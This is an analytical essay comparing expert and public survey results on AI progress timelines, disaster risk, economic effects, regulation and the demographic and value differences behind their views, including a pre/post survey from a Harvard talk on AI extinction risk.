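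The public and the experts made similar forecasts for the end of 2026, with medians of 3 and 3.4 hours. The public therefore expected the record of 1.5 hours to double in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half more doublings, yet the public's median date for 8 hours was about ten years after the end of 2026. Medians from separate questions do not describe any one person's forecast, but the contrast suggests that many respondents had no settled view of how fast AI improves and chose a distant year because eight hours sounded difficult.

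Other LEAP forecasts mostly point the same way. Stanford HAI compared the two groups on 68 forecasts and found that they agreed on only 9 percent of those about AI's capabilities. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, compared with 10 percent for the public. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80 percent, which must be an error, because its main text and its chart both give 18.)

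The public doesn't see AI as a minor technology, even though it expects slower progress than experts do on most things that can be measured. In about a quarter of the comparisons about capabilities, the public expected faster progress. For instance, it gave AI a better chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Pew also found that 40 percent of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to "think on its own" within 20 years, while 48 percent of experts considered this unlikely. People may find it easier to imagine a machine that thinks for itself than one that gets steadily better at doing a day's programming.

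### Who expects more disasters?

LEAP's and Pew's results seem to contradict each other on whether experts or the public worry more about serious harm. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public only 35 percent. In Pew's survey, however, 35 percent of adults but 20 percent of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years.

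The two figures of 35 percent measure different things. Pew's is the share of respondents who chose a high category, and LEAP's is the median probability respondents gave. LEAP also defined the harm precisely, while Pew let respondents decide what "major harm to humans" meant. Some of the public may have thought of job losses or loneliness among teenagers. An expert may have thought of something close to the end of civilization and called it unlikely, while being fairly sure that a software failure will kill 50 people somewhere by 2050. LEAP's experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires AI to turn against people.

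Expectations about speed could also explain part of the gap in LEAP. If rapid progress makes disasters more likely, as the panel's experts believe, people who expect slow progress should expect fewer disasters, even if they are just as worried about what a powerful system could do. The institute has not published a calculation that separates expectations about speed from worry about powerful systems, so we don't know how much of the 27-point gap would remain between experts and members of the public who expect the same rate of progress.

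### Do outsiders lack the concern?

Most people outside the field do not expect AI to advance as fast as experts predict. But the public fears insufficient regulation about as often as experts do, and has less confidence in the government's ability to regulate. Fear of extreme outcomes also extends beyond experts. In a 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

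This suggests that the two groups may worry about regulation for different reasons. Many experts, like the software engineer imagined earlier, expect rapid progress, so they could fear that any normal legislative process will be too slow. Members of the public who expect slow progress, like the retired legislative aide, must have some other reason, such as distrust of politicians or a belief that companies already have too much freedom.

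LEAP's question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI system could have tested whether the public expects slower governments as well as slower AI. The institute's summary gives medians for experts and superforecasters but not for the public. A public median much later than 2030 would be the first good evidence that the public expects both.

### How much should government do?

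*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the general public with academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers and superforecasters. All five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and the median respondent in each expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, slightly faster than most official forecasts. So although the public in LEAP expected slower progress than the experts did, it still expected considerable progress.

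The groups disagreed more about what government should do. Among economists, 71.8 percent supported retraining workers for an economy with AI. Only 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and 13.7 percent supported a job guarantee, a government offer of work to anyone who wants it. The public supported all three programs.

Economists may be reluctant because they think a job guarantee would cost too much or work badly. Their reluctance does not show that they are complacent about AI, since they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. These policy preferences affect how people judge a government's speed. If a government has only just expanded retraining, a voter who wants a job guarantee will think it is far behind,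 while an economist might think it has done most of what is needed.

Karger and colleagues also found far more disagreement within each group than between the groups' averages. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from differing views on how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than on how soon such AI would arrive. Two experts who expect the same AI systems in the same year can therefore still disagree about how large a response government will need to prepare.

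### Is the gap widening?

Some coverage of Stanford HAI's April 2026 AI Index presented the gap between experts and the public as growing. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) illustrated this by comparing the 10 percent of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI with the 56 percent of experts who expected it to have a positive impact on the country. These figures come from different questions. In Pew's 2024 figures, 11 percent of the public and 47 percent of experts were more excited than concerned, while 17 percent of the public and 56 percent of experts expected a positive impact. Mixing the questions makes the gap look 7 to 10 points wider than it was on either one.

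The AI Index based its comparison of experts' and the public's optimism mainly on Pew's 2024 survey. A single survey of experts can show a wide gap but can't show that it is widening. Pew has surveyed the public repeatedly, and the share who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 10 percent in 2023 and has barely changed since. If experts' views stayed the same throughout, the gap grew by about 8 points between 2021 and 2023 and then stopped growing. But Pew has no earlier figures for experts, so their excitement may have risen or fallen.

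LEAP offers a better test, because the same people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, on its ten-point scale.

| Average rating | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

The gap between experts and the public grew by 0.13 points, or about a fifth, but this could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the changes followed a bell curve. The comparison covered at least 200 experts, so the margin of error on their average change would be roughly 1.96 × 0.9/√200, or 0.12 points. The experts' rise of 0.20 points is therefore probably real. The growth in the gap, however, is about as large as the experts' margin of error alone, and the public's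 average has its own margin.

The gap between the public and superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 points, which is harder to dismiss. Neither result shows growing disagreement about whether AI is good, because the scale measures only how important people expect it to be. A person who expects AI to ruin the country could give it a 10. Every group's average rose, but the experts' and superforecasters' averages rose faster than the public's.

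A careless comparison could also suggest that the gap has shrunk. In spring 2026, LEAP asked almost the same question as Pew, about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In LEAP's survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 42.0 percent of the public expected a positive impact, a gap of 15.5 points compared with Pew's 39. The experts' figures are nearly identical in the two surveys, so almost all of the difference comes from the public. Other polls don't show Americans becoming so much more positive in under two years. LEAP's members of the public have agreed to answer questions about AI roughly every month, and are probably more interested in it than most people, or have become so.

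### Does knowledge explain the difference?

If experts are more positive because they know more about AI, knowledgeable people outside the field should be more positive too. The LEAP results partly fit this, since members of the public who regularly make forecasts about AI were much more positive than Pew's ordinary adults. But LEAP may have attracted people who already liked AI. The superforecasters are stronger evidence because most of them are not AI specialists. Even so, 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected a positive impact, more than the experts did, and they also expected faster progress. People don't need to work in AI to hold either view, though superforecasters may differ from the public in many other ways, such as education and income.

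Knowing more about AI should also make experts more pessimistic than the public about jobs wherever AI is better at replacing workers than people realize. For example, Pew found that 51 percent of experts thought AI could already drive people around better than human drivers, compared with 19 percent of the public. Accordingly, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect losses among lawyers but less likely to expect them among teachers, a mix that general enthusiasm for AI would not explain.

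Lack of knowledge probably accounts for many of the public's "not sure" answers. Pew found that a third of adults could not say whether AI was more likely to help or harm them, compared with 9 percent of experts. O'Donovan and colleagues think the people closest to AI are more uncertain about it, as sociologists have found with other technologies. Pew's results do not fit that idea well, though "not sure" can mean that someone has never considered the question, which is different from a scientist's doubts about the evidence.

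More knowledge does not seem to reduce concern about weak regulation. The 50-state survey in Stanford HAI's report found that 46 percent of college graduates expected that federal regulation would not go far enough, compared with 34 percent of people with no education beyond high school. If ignorance caused the public's worry about weak regulation, the less educated group should have been more worried.

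### Jobs, money and trust

Experts may also be positive because they have something to gain. If so, company staff should be more positive than academics, and Pew found that they were. Sixty-three percent of experts at private companies expected a positive impact, compared with 55 percent of those at universities. But the gap between university experts and the public was still 38 points, almost the same as the 39-point gap between all experts and the public. Company and university experts differed more in their opinions of companies. Thirty-nine percent of those at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of those at universities.

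Academics have a stake in AI too, since it brings them grants, students and job offers. Among all experts, 76 percent expected to benefit personally, and among those at universities, 75 percent did. Many members of the public, by contrast, fear that AI will take their jobs. A retail worker and a machine-learning professor could agree about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it will be good, because it will affect them differently.

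People who expect a technology to do good are also more likely to make it their career, which would create a gap between experts and the public even if no one's job affected their opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which scientists saw lower risks and higher benefits than the public did in nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The same gap in such different fields suggests that part of it has little to do with AI itself. Career choice and a professional stake in the technology would both predict this pattern, and the paired surveys can't tell them apart. A survey that followed students from before they chose a field could help separate the two explanations.

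Differences in trust are too small to explain the gap on benefits. The public was only 9 points more likely than experts to lack confidence in the government and 4 points more likely to lack confidence in companies. But distrust of companies may help explain why the two groups agree on regulation, since more than half of each doubt that companies will behave responsibly and more than half of each want the government to go further. People who distrust the government don't necessarily want stricter rules, however. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (70 to 54 percent) but less likely to fear that it would do too little (55 to 64 percent).

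Experts are more willing than the public to trust AI itself. According to Wiblin, who interviewed a Pew researcher about the results, 51 percent of experts but 13 percent of the public thought they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them. That gap is nearly as wide as the one on benefits, but experts' greater trust may be another result of their optimism rather than its cause.

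### Gender, background and values

Three quarters of Pew's experts were men, and men were more positive than women in both groups. The difference was especially large among experts.

| Expect a positive impact on the US | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 63% | 36% |
| Public | 22% | 12% |

Gender explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. If half of the experts had been women and the answers within each sex had stayed the same, about 50 percent of experts would have expected a positive impact, and the gap would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Female experts were also considerably more positive than men in the general public.

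Ethnic background could account for a similar amount of the gap. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31 percent of English-speaking Asian adults in the general public expected a positive impact, compared with 15 percent of White adults. If the public had the experts' ethnic makeup, about 24 percent would have been positive instead of 17. The effects of gender and ethnicity may overlap, but even added together they leave roughly two thirds of the gap unexplained. Age explains very little, since experts of all ages gave almost the same answers.

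Values are harder to measure, but differences between male and female experts suggest that they matter. Female experts were much more worried than male experts about bias and the misuse of personal data. Only 27 percent of the women thought that AI designers took women's views into account well, compared with 50 percent of the men. Both groups have professional knowledge of AI and share many career interests, so the women's greater concern is evidence that people who understand a technology equally well can still judge it differently, depending on whom they expect it to serve.

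### Familiarity with arguments about safety

Experts might also disagree with the public, and with one another, because some people have heard the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous and others have not. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that experts' worry was linked to their familiarity with these arguments, but it can't show which came first.

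Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event on March 11, 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. In both surveys, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times.

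| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Of the 35 people whose estimates changed, 29 raised them. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, at least 29 increases would occur only about once in 17,000 times. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which exaggerates the effect because people chose from broad ranges and the median person moved up by one range. The average rose less, from about 51 to 57 percent. The drop among experts comes from two people.

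The event shows that newcomers can become more worried within about an hour of hearing the arguments. It gives much less support to the idea that unfamiliarity explains why some people are unconcerned, because before the event people who knew little about the subject were about as worried as those who knew a great deal. The attendees had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so they hardly represent the public. Their average estimate beforehand was about 51 percent, compared with 16 percent among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 ESPAI. Those researchers, however, were not told to assume that nobody would restrain the companies.

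Hearing safety arguments seems to make people more worried, so familiarity with them also can't explain why experts are more positive than the public. That familiarity could help explain why LEAP's experts gave a higher chance of a major AI disaster than the public did, but so could the experts' expectation of faster progress.

A better experiment would randomly assign members of the public to hear the arguments for danger, the arguments against, or a talk on something else, and question them again a few weeks later. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and collected the second answers right after the event, when some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Researchers could also ask participants how soon they expect powerful AI and whether they expect government to be ready for it. If the arguments changed only the answers about timing, that would suggest people's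 expectations of government do not depend on how fast they think AI is moving.
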